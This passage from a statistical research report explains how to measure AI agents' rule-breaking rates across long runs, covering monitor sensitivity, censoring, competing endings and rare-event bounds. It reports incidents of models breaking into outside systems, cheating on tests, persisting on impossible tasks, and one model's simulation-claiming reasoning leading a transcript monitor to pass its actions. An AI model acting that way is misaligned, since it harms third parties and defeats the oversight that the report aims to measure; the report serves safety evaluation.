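| Internal research model | Flagged only where the model stated the harm it had caused | 7% |

These percentages are not sensitivities, because some of the actions were harmless, but they suggest that a monitor's sensitivity can differ greatly from one incident to another. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the transcript monitor to classify the model's actions as acceptable. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

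An effect like this could also change sensitivity within a run. Anthropic questioned copies of Mythos 5 at different points in the transcript and found them much less likely to acknowledge possible harm after the model had committed to its plan. If agents commonly rationalize violations in this way, a monitor that relies on their reasoning will miss more violations later in a run and hide a rise in risk.

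Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single automated judge than about comparisons between conditions. Comparing early and late steps is safer only if the judge makes the same errors in both.

### Checking early and late steps by hand

Researchers can test whether the judge's error rates differ between early and late steps by drawing random samples of both and having people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each part of the run, which researchers can use to correct that part's measured rate of rule-breaking.

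Checking a random sample by hand takes a lot of time when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 steps contains one violation on average. To collect about 50 early and 50 late violations, people would have to read 100,000 steps, which would take more than 3,300 hours at two minutes per step.

False positives are much easier to correct, because people can read every flagged step. In the apparent-rise example, the judge flags about 190 of 100,000 early steps and 390 of 100,000 late ones. Reading all 580 would take about 19 hours and show 90 real violations in each group, so the apparent rise would disappear.

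Missed violations are the detection errors that take the most checking to find. In the hidden-rise example, the judge misses 110 of the 200 violations in 100,000 late steps. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged late steps would contain none of them about a third of the time, so the check could easily fail to reveal the fall in sensitivity.

Researchers could use fewer resources by testing the judge on violations they can prove by other means. For example, the judge in ScopeBench flagged all 46 runs in which a tool's output contained the secret code. If researchers knew the step at which each proven violation occurred, they could compare the judge's sensitivity early and late in a run. They could also insert known violations at different points in real records. Either test could overstate the judge's sensitivity if proven or inserted violations are easier to notice than others.

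People miss violations too. When two annotators independently read 80 of the coffee-ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. If people also overlook more in long records, checking a sample by hand can miss the same rise that the judge misses. Having two people read each sampled step would catch some of the violations that one person overlooks, but it would double the cost.

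## Runs that end early

Even a perfect judge could find violations only in the steps an agent took. Many runs end well before the late steps that researchers want to study, and the reason they end can make the estimated hazard too high or too low.

### How runs end

A run may end because the agent completes its task or makes a safe stop, where it reports that it can't do the task within the rules or hands the work to a person. A monitor may shut the run down, the software may crash, or the run may use up its budget of steps, tokens or minutes. A violation sometimes ends the run too. Even if the agent carries on after a violation, the run is no longer at risk of a first one.

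The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records ended for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package, Opus 4.7 stopped when its target's server no longer responded, and an early version of Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. Only the internal research model chose to stop. Because the Mythos 5 run timed out, a count of its repeat violations would depend partly on the time limit.

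A run is censored when observation stops before a violation occurs, so what happens later is unknown. A competing event ends the run and makes a later violation impossible. Completing the task is a competing event, since an agent that has fixed a billing bug and shut down won't delete the database later.

Whether a run that exhausts its step budget counts as censored depends on the question. If an operator will always stop agents at step 100, no rule can be broken at step 101, so the run is complete. If the operator is considering raising the limit to 200, runs that stopped at step 100 are censored, because they would have continued and nobody knows what the agents would have done.

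Censoring does little harm when it is unrelated to how a run is going. For task success, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) require in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that, among runs of the same task, the stopping time be independent of when the outcome would have become clear. They say a fixed budget meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not. The same reasoning applies to rule violations.

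Giving every run the same token limit can still bias the estimate if researchers measure the hazard per step. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens per step gets 100 steps, while one that writes 2,500 gets only 40. If agents write more when they are struggling, and struggling agents break more rules, then fewer of the riskier runs reach the later steps. The estimated hazard per step can then fall at those steps even if no agent's behavior changes during its run.

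### Counting the runs still at risk

The simplest error is to keep counting runs that have already ended. Suppose a researcher starts 1,000 runs. Ten have a first violation in steps 1 to 50, 590 finish at step 50, and 400 go on to step 100. Four of those 400 have a violation in steps 51 to 100.

| | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| First violations | 10 | 4 |
| Runs at risk when the block begins | 1,000 | 400 |
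| Violations divided by runs started | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Violations divided by runs at risk | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Dividing by runs started makes the risk seem to fall by more than half, although it stayed the same for the runs still going. The error can also hide a real rise. If eight of the 400 runs had contained a violation, the risk would have doubled to 2.0%, but dividing by runs started would show a fall to 0.8%.

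To avoid this error, researchers need to know the step at which each run ended. They don't need to know why it ended, because they remove both finished and crashed runs from the count of runs still at risk. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the same rule for patients, who are removed from the count after a failure of any cause.

The reason a run ends does matter for calculating how many runs will contain a violation. In the example, 14 of the 1,000 runs (1.4%) contain one. The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to estimate survival from censored data, would treat the 590 finished runs as censored. It would then combine the two hazards, giving 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2.0%. As *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* explains, this is the risk "as if nothing else could happen before". The Aalen-Johansen method accounts for runs that finish without a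 violation and gives 1.4%.

An operator with the same mix of jobs should expect violations in 1.4% of runs. The 2.0% figure applies to jobs that all last 100 steps, but only if the 590 finished runs would have had the same risk as the other 400 had they continued. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this kind of independence assumption untestable, because a patient who has died of one cause can no longer die of another. The same problem arises here because an agent that has finished its task takes no further steps on it.

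*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends allowing for competing events when they are at least as common as the event of interest, or when they affect more than 10% of patients. Most studies of agents would meet both criteria, since completed runs usually far outnumber violations.

### When the safest runs finish first

Dividing by the number of runs at risk isn't enough if runs that end early are safer than the ones that continue. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 impossible ones. Its hazard is constant at 0.02% per step on the easy tasks, which it finishes at step 50, and at 0.2% per step on the impossible ones, where it keeps trying until its budget runs out at step 100.

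| | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs at risk when the block begins | 1,000 | 0 |
| Impossible runs at risk when the block begins | 1,000 | 905 |
| First violations | 105 | 86 |
| Estimated hazard per step | About 0.11% | 0.2% |

The estimated hazard nearly doubles at step 51, although the actual hazard doesn't change during any run. The apparent rise is larger when impossible tasks are less common. If they made up 22% of the tasks, the estimate would rise from about 0.06% to 0.2%, because the easy runs would lower the early estimate further.

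Leaving out unfinished runs creates a different problem. In this example, it would remove every run on an impossible task, and the share of runs with a violation would appear to be 1% instead of 9.6%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes the same problem with accuracy scores. It shows three answers by one model to the same maths question: a correct one that took 1,478 tokens, a wrong one that took 3,032, and one still unfinished at the limit of 4,096. Among finished answers, accuracy would be 100% with a budget of 2,000 tokens but 50% with a budget of 3,500, because the larger budget lets the wrong answer finish too.

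The difference in risk between solvable and impossible tasks can be large. In the hacking evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, never-solved tasks were about 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on the agents' message board. Bouke calculated this from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) by dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in the group:

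(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of that gap may come from longer runs. Agents probably work longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more steps in which to find the board. If runs on never-solved tasks lasted five times as long, the difference per step might be closer to ninefold.

Run length also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer. As Bouke reads OpenAI's chart, participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and about 7% at the highest. Longer runs would contain more violations even if the hazard were constant, so the chart alone doesn't show that the hazard rises.

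Agents often keep working on impossible tasks. Bouke cites FeasiGen, a benchmark that removes a tool the task requires. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. If a data set includes tasks like these, its late steps may come largely from agents that should have stopped.

Researchers can remove this apparent rise by estimating the hazard separately for solvable and impossible tasks. They should classify each task by other evidence, such as whether any model has ever solved it, rather than by whether the run in question finished. Otherwise a violation that disrupted the work could put a run in the "unfinished" group, and the grouping itself would create a link between violations and unfinished runs.

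### Monitors and crashes

A monitor that stops risky runs can make the agents seem to become safer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are risky, with a 10% chance of a violation in each block of 50 steps, and the other 900 have a 1% chance. In the first block, 19 runs have a violation, or 1.9%. At step 50, a monitor stops 80 of the 90 risky runs that remain. In the second block, about ten of the 901 runs still going have a violation, or 1.1%.

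Without the monitor, the figure for the second block would have been about 1.8%. The monitor has made the system safer without making any individual run less risky. If an operator concluded from the fall that agents become less likely to break rules after 50 steps, and switched the monitor off, the second-block figure would rise to about 1.8%.

This problem will affect data from companies that have recently tightened their controls. Anthropic now has monitors that halt evaluation and training runs when a model probes its sandbox (the closed environment it works in) or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Researchers can't see what the model would have done after a halt, so late violations could appear less common than in older data even if the models hadn't changed.

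A monitor loses less information if it blocks an action but lets the run continue. The monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code does this, so the agent can choose another action. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar and was blocked again. If the monitor had ended each run at the first block, the data would not include those later attempts.

Researchers can correct for a monitor's stops by letting a random sample of the flagged runs continue. In the example, they could continue 20 of the 80 flagged runs in a sealed copy of the environment. About two would have a violation. Counting each of the 20 runs four times, to represent all 80, brings the estimate back to about 1.8%.

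This works because the researchers know each run's chance of continuing. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses the same principle to predict how long agents will take to finish tasks. Researchers choose when to stop observing each run according to known probabilities, so the censoring meets the required independence condition by design. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) likewise lets researchers decide how many times to sample a model's answers to each prompt while waiting for the first unsafe one.

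Crashes can seem random when they aren't. The content-filter crashes in the Who&When collection may be an example. Wang, Wen and colleagues found them in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs but in none of the 126 algorithm-generated ones. The collection contains only failed runs, so these figures don't give a crash rate for agents in general.

A content filter stops runs based on what they contain. If it tends to stop runs in which agents discuss something dangerous, it affects the hazard in the same way as a monitor that removes risky runs. If it reacts to harmless text, it may do little more than reduce the amount of data. Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report which was more common.

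People can also blame the wrong part of the system for a crash. In 25 of the 26 runs, the test software supplied the final answer, but the collection's labels blame an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend that reports separate runs ended by the software from agents' errors. A hazard estimate should count such a run as at risk only until the crash.

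### Competing endings

Bouke combines the possible endings in one model. At each step, a run either continues or ends in completion, a safe stop, a monitor's intervention or an "escape", his word for an action that has an effect outside the permitted scope.

Let s be the hazard of completion, g that of a safe stop, d that of a monitor's intervention and e that of an escape. The chance that the run ends at step t is their sum:

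h(t) = s(t) + g(t) + e(t) + d(t)

For a run to end in an escape at step t, it must first get through all the earlier steps without ending. The chance of an escape within a budget of K steps adds up these possibilities:

F(K) = Σ e(t) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)), for t from 1 to K

This is a standard formula for competing events. If the hazards are constant, it becomes:

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

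Bouke gives an example in which escape and completion have equal hazards and nothing else can end the run. If both hazards are 1% per attempt, about 9.1% of runs escape within ten attempts (Bouke prints 9.2%), and 82% are still going. If both are 10%, 44.6% escape and only 11% are still going. With unlimited attempts, half the runs would escape in both cases. Comparing the two hazards is therefore not enough to predict how many runs will escape within a given number of attempts.

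The formula also shows why a task that can't be completed is dangerous even if the hazard of an escape is low. In the table, that hazard is always 0.1% per step, and there is no monitor.

| Situation | Completion hazard | Safe-stop hazard | Escapes with an unlimited budget | Longest budget with 5% escapes or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | 1.9% | 0% | 5% | No limit needed |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 0% | 0.9% | 10% | 68 steps |
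| Impossible task, agent never stops | 0% | 0% | 100% | 51 steps |

The agent has the same chance of escaping at each step in all three situations. The results differ because runs on the solvable task usually end for another reason before the agent escapes, while runs in the last row end only when the agent escapes or the budget runs out.

Making it easier for agents to stop can reduce violations without changing the chance of a violation at each step. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When it could flag a task for human review, the rate fell to 9%.

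If every run ended in either cheating or a stop, and the chance of each was the same at every step, a twelvefold rise in the chance of stopping at each step would explain the whole fall in the cheating rate. But the new option may also have made GPT-5 less likely to cheat at each step. Bouke points out that the overall rates can't distinguish these explanations. A record of when each run stopped or cheated would help.

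An agent's attempt to stop doesn't always end the run. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It tried to abort with a command, but the command failed because of a configuration error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish the task and broke into other organisations' systems.

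Bouke's model separates the chance that an agent tries to stop from the chance that the attempt succeeds. In this run, the agent tried to stop eight times and failed each time. A log that recorded only how the run ended would show an exhausted token budget but not the attempts to stop.

A broken abort command can also produce a misleading trend. If the command had worked in this case, the run would have ended early as a safe stop. Instead, the run continued and added a violation at a later step. In a data set with many broken abort commands, late steps would include many agents that had run out of permitted options, and the hazard could rise with step number because of a software fault.

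### Budgets that agents know about

Bogdanov and colleagues' waiting experiment shows how to estimate a hazard when the only censoring comes from a fixed limit, in this case 20 steps per run. The event was claiming the smaller reward early. The experiment had no monitors or safe stops, and only 15 of the 84,540 runs were invalid.

The researchers turned each run into a series of rows, one for every step at which the agent could still claim. An agent that claimed at step 7 contributed six rows marked 0 and one marked 1. An agent that never claimed contributed 20 rows marked 0 and was treated as censored at step 20. The researchers then fitted this model to all the rows:

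log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + Xβ

Here α(t) has a separate value for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall in any pattern. X describes the model and the experimental conditions, such as the persona the agent was given, and β measures their effects. For example, telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. If the adult persona had a hazard of 0.5% at some step, the child persona's would be about 4.2%.

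This version of the model assumes that each condition has the same effect on the odds at every step, so it gives all eight language models the same pattern over time, shifted up or down. Bogdanov and colleagues found the differences in pattern between language models by drawing a separate survival curve for each one. A study of escalation that fitted only the combined equation could miss an agent whose risk rose while the others' fell.

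The agents also knew that the larger reward came after 20 steps, and they saw the current step number. At step 18 there were always two steps left, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's behaviour depended on how long it had waited or how long it still had to wait. The agent's hazard at step 18 might be quite different in a 40-step version.

The same uncertainty applies to any agent that knows its budget. Some developers want agents to respond to their budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that are told after each step how many tokens they have left and instructed to revise their plans accordingly. An agent near its limit might skip a required check or use a forbidden shortcut to finish in time, or it might decide to stop.

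Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.1% per step until the last ten steps of its budget, when it rises to 1%. With a 50-step budget, the hazard rises at step 41, and about 13% of full-length runs have a violation. A researcher who assumed the hazard would stay at 1% from step 41 on would predict violations in about 47% of 100-step runs. But with a 100-step budget, the hazard wouldn't rise until step 91, and the true figure would be about 17%.

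The estimates for the 50-step budget would still be correct for that budget. Bouke argues more generally that a hazard estimated under one budget remains valid for that budget even if the agent knows the limit, but the estimate may not apply to other budgets. He proposes testing agents with several budgets, both with and without telling them the limit. If the hazard rises at the same step under every budget, a plausible cause is how long the run has lasted. If the rise moves with the limit, the agent is probably responding to the number of steps it has left.

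Rerunning an agent with a larger budget gives some information about what happens after a cut-off, but the new run may take a different course. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, 42 runs by three agents had reached a limit of 40 messages. The researchers repeated them with a limit of 80. Fifteen of the new runs finished within 40 messages, 20 finished later, and seven reached the new limit. Only 27 of them therefore show anything about what agents do after the 40th message, and the other 15 show that agents sometimes reach a limit by chance. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) took a similar approach to runs that had exhausted their budgets. Some agents produced much better work without the cut-off, but most of the weak results had other causes.

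## Estimating a rate from few events or none

Even when researchers know exactly how long each run was at risk, a low violation rate may leave them with only a few violations, or none. A count of zero limits how high the hazard can plausibly be, but doesn't mean that the hazard is zero.

### The bound after zero events

If an agent has the same probability p of breaking a rule in each of n independent trials, the chance of no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

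(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were above this bound, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero violations in 300 trials gives a bound of about 1%, and zero in 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers on it has an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on its rate of harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Cutting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

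Clean results also make it hard to distinguish one low rate from another. Kaur calculates that getting no harmful answers out of 520 is 77% as likely when the true rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%. A developer who saw clean results before and after a safety fix could not tell whether the fix had halved the rate.

The bound can also be wrong, up to 5% of the time. In one test in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a random scheduler had a 1 in 70 chance of success (1.43%) but failed in all 256 attempts, which had only a 2.5% chance of happening. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.16%, which is below the true rate. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did worse. It gave the overall success rate an interval of zero width, because resampling attempts that all failed can only produce more failures.

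Empty counts can also create a false trend, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls the "empty-tail artifact". In that study, tools failed at random at chosen rates, and the three lowest rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%) produced no failures in 90 batches of 50 trials. Only about 2.4 failures were expected in total, so zero was unsurprising.

The hazard can similarly seem to fall to zero at the end of a run, because few runs get that far. If only 50 runs reach the last 50 steps and the hazard is a constant 0.1% per step, there is an 8% chance that those steps contain no violations.

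### What clean runs show about longer ones

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs of 100 steps without a violation. That is 30,000 clean steps, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% per step. This bound depends on the steps being independent and having the same probability of a violation.

If the hazard can vary from step to step, the bound for each step must come only from the runs that reached it. Only 300 runs reached step 80, so the bound for that step is about 1%, a hundred times higher than under a constant hazard. The bound for a whole 100-step run is also about 1%, and it holds however the hazard varies, provided the runs are independent.

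None of the 300 runs went past step 100. An operator who wants to allow 1,000 steps therefore has to make an assumption about the hazard in the other 900. In the table, the hazard is 0.01% for the first 100 steps.

| Hazard after step 100 | Chance of a violation in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 60% |

The 300 clean runs are equally likely under every row, so they can't be used to choose between the rows. Quoting 9.5% as the upper bound for a 1,000-step run means assuming that the hazard doesn't rise after step 100, which is often what the operator wants to find out.

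Thirty runs of 1,000 steps also total 30,000 steps, and they measure the per-run violation rate directly. If none of the runs contains a violation, the upper bound on that rate is 9.5%. This bound is no lower than the earlier one, but it requires no assumption about steps that nobody observed.

A bound covers only conditions like those in the sample, so, as Kaur points out, a clean result on test prompts places no limit on the rate in real use unless something links the two. If the agent had no way to reach the production database in any of the 300 runs, those runs can't show what it would do with the password. The bound also rises if the judge misses violations (it doubles if the judge catches only half) or if the runs resemble one another.

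### How many violations a trend needs

A researcher can test whether risk rises during a run by comparing the number of first violations in the first and second halves of the run. Suppose both halves contain the same number of steps at risk. If the hazard is constant, each violation is equally likely to fall in either half. If the hazard is twice as high in the second half, two-thirds of the violations should fall there.

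The researcher therefore needs enough violations to tell a share of two-thirds from a share of one-half. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and to require an 80% chance of finding a real one, which is called 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of violations, D, is:

D = [1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)]² / (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 69

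The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The first square root measures how much the share varies by chance when the hazard is constant, and the second measures the same when the hazard doubles. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two shares.

At an average hazard of 0.1% per step, collecting 70 violations takes about 70,000 steps, or 700 runs of 100 steps. At 0.01%, it takes about 700,000 steps. Detecting a smaller rise in the hazard takes far more data.

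| Hazard in the second half, relative to the first | Share of violations in the second half | Violations needed | Steps needed at an average of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 55% | About 950 | About 950,000 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 194 | About 194,000 |
| 2 times | 67% | 69 | About 69,000 |
| 3 times | 75% | 29 | About 29,000 |

A few violations can easily split unevenly by chance. If the hazard is constant, at least five of six violations will fall in the same half 22% of the time. If five fell in the second half and one in the first, the hazard would seem to have risen fivefold. With only five violations, no split could meet the 5% standard, because even the most uneven split, with all five in the same half, would occur by chance 6% of the time.

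Small counts also hide real increases. If the hazard doubles in the second half and a study finds six violations, there is a 32% chance that the second half has no more violations than the first.

### Two ways to inflate a rate

Some methods of calculating a rate make it too high even when there is plenty of data. One is to average 1/T, where T is the step of the first violation. If an agent first breaks a rule at step 50, it seems natural to call its rate 1 in 50, and then to average these rates over many runs. But with a constant hazard p, the average is:

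average of 1/T = [p / (1 − p)] × ln(1/p)

For a hazard of 1%, this comes to 4.65%, more than four times the true rate. The earliest violations cause most of the error. About 1% of runs break the rule at the first step, and each counts as a rate of 100%, so those runs alone add about one percentage point to the average. Late violations can't offset them because 1/T never falls below zero.

The error grows if runs have a step limit and the researcher leaves out runs without a violation. With a limit of 100 steps, the average of 1/T among the remaining runs is about 7%.

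This bias can hide the fact that an agent breaks rules more often after its first violation. Suppose an agent's hazard is 1% before its first violation and 4% afterwards. A researcher who used the average of 1/T, which is 4.65%, as the rate before the violation would conclude that the agent had become slightly safer.

Dividing the total number of first violations by the total number of steps at risk removes most of the bias. A little remains if the researcher stops after a chosen number of violations. For example, stopping at the tenth violation and dividing ten by the total steps overstates a low hazard by about 11%. Dividing nine by the total steps minus one corrects this.

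The other method is to start a count because an incident occurred. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, and after a violation its operator reviews 100 steps, the last of which is the violation. The review always finds that violation, and the other 99 steps contain about 0.1 violations on average. The estimated rate is therefore about 1.1%, eleven times too high. Reviewing 1,000 steps would give about 0.2%, still twice the true rate.

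If the operator then adds a new instruction and counts violations over the next 10,000 steps, the rate will probably be close to 0.1% again. The instruction will seem to have cut the risk by about 90% even if it did nothing. In this example, the operator can solve the problem by excluding the violation that prompted the review, along with its step, from the count. Anthropic's July search for break-ins avoided this bias because another company's incident prompted it.

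### Splitting a violation into stages

Rare violations can take many steps to appear, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their rate without observing any. One approach suits violations that require several stages. To delete a production database, for example, an agent may have to find the password, connect to the live server and issue the command. Researchers can start the agent at each stage and see whether it completes that stage.

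Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such tests show if the agent fails all of them. They use results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who tested whether AI models could complete tasks that might help them spread on their own. One task had four stages, and two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every stage.

If all four stages have the same success probability p, the upper bound for each stage is about 8.8%, the value of p at which 40 failures in a row have a 2.5% chance. The bound for a long series of attempts, each at one stage, depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

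If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the chance of such a run within B attempts is at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is 10 attempts. An agent that saves a password in its notes has kept some of its progress, so the limit of 169 would not apply.

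The method assumes that the agent must pass the stages in order and has no other route. It also assumes that, whatever has already happened, the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests do not check it.

A shared cause can make the transport assumption false. If misreading one rule lets an agent through two stages, and it misreads the rule in 8.8% of runs, it will pass both stages in 8.8% of runs, but multiplying the two probabilities would give only 0.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite some evidence of such underestimates in practice from Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates based on stages can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

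### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Another approach uses near misses. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test, yet still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then use the riskiest queries to predict the highest chance for any query in a much larger set.

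They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

This is a straight line, so they estimate a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to a larger n. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The method also worked fairly well for choices such as seeking power, although the models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than using tools.

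*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that these forecasts assume that the highest scores will keep following the straight line and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be the riskiest. The second assumption is hard to guarantee. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about 100.

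Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training models to make their worst cases easier to predict, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world.

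*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable test of a related method. It divided 7,725 harmful queries at random, using 30% to forecast the risk of the other 70%. But the queries were paraphrases of only 309 originals, so a random division would put versions of almost every original in both sets. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the method handles unfamiliar kinds of query.

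For an agent, the equivalent of the riskiest query is the most dangerous situation it meets during a run. If the test runs stop at step 100 and the most dangerous situations arise later, the test set won't include them and the forecast for late steps will be too low, which would hide a real rise in risk.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare responses in successive rounds. In each round, a program finds the prompts that produce the most extreme responses and generates variations on them. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, six rounds reach responses with a one-in-a-million chance. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

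This requires a measure of how close each response came to the event. Length is one such measure, but it is less obvious how close an agent came to deleting a database. The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompts that the program generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates in real use.

### Estimating risk from inside the model

All of these methods rely on watching what a model does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the risk from the model's internal workings instead, without having to find an input that makes it fail. The researchers start with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and work out, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. The description of the final layer gives the probability of a harmful output.

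For example, suppose a harmful action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. The probability of the action is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but 1% if they always occur together. The estimate depends heavily on how well the researchers understand the links between features. It also requires a program that can recognise harmful outputs and a realistic description of the inputs. When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, the proposed methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the event and then corrects the estimate for having searched.

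Some of the same researchers have since had better results on simple networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples. At that probability, 5,695 samples would almost always contain no events. However, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for.

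Results on trained language models are more mixed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top choice. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and events with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They could check the estimates against the results of about four billion random inputs.

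For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that produced the event and returned an estimate of zero. A method that treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. These tests involved a single output token, whereas an agent's violation may depend on thousands of tokens and on what its tools return.

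## Steps that differ in kind and in stakes

When violations are rare, researchers often pool every kind of step to collect enough of them. But steps differ in how much damage they can do. Reading a file usually does little, but an agent can't take back a message it has sent to a customer, and deleting a database may destroy years of work. If the mix of steps changes during a run, the pooled violation rate changes too, even if the rate for each kind of step stays the same.

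The mix of actions often changes during a run. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that about 96% of command-line runs began with the agent inspecting its environment, although more than half also included an action in that first turn. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), agents researching and writing reports in a shared workspace mostly listed files near the start, while replacing and deleting became more common later.

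The order in which an agent takes different kinds of steps depends on the model. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch. GPT 5.4 wrote nearly all its code in one early turn, while Claude models mixed probing and writing throughout. In *AutoSpec* (2026), which tested agents on formally verified software, Opus 5.5 read mostly near the start, while Opus 4.5 kept returning to reading. On the same task, the violation rate could therefore seem to rise for one model and fall for another.

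An agent's settings also change its mix of actions. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared Opus 4.8 at four levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, actions per run rose from 31 to 54, while the share that changed files fell from 19.9% to 15.4%. If each file change had a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule and every other action had a 0.01% chance, the violation rate per step would fall from about 0.11% to 0.09%. But the expected number of violations per 100 runs would rise from 3.4 to 4.6, because the runs are longer.

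### A rise caused by the mix

Suppose reading always carries a 0.01% risk of a violation and external actions, such as sending messages or deleting data, always carry 0.5%. External actions make up 10% of steps early in a run, while the agent explores, and 40% later, when it carries out the work. The pooled rates are:

early: 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.5% ≈ 0.06%

late: 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 0.5% ≈ 0.21%

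The rate more than triples although neither kind of step has become riskier. Standardisation removes this apparent rise by applying the same mix to both parts of the run:

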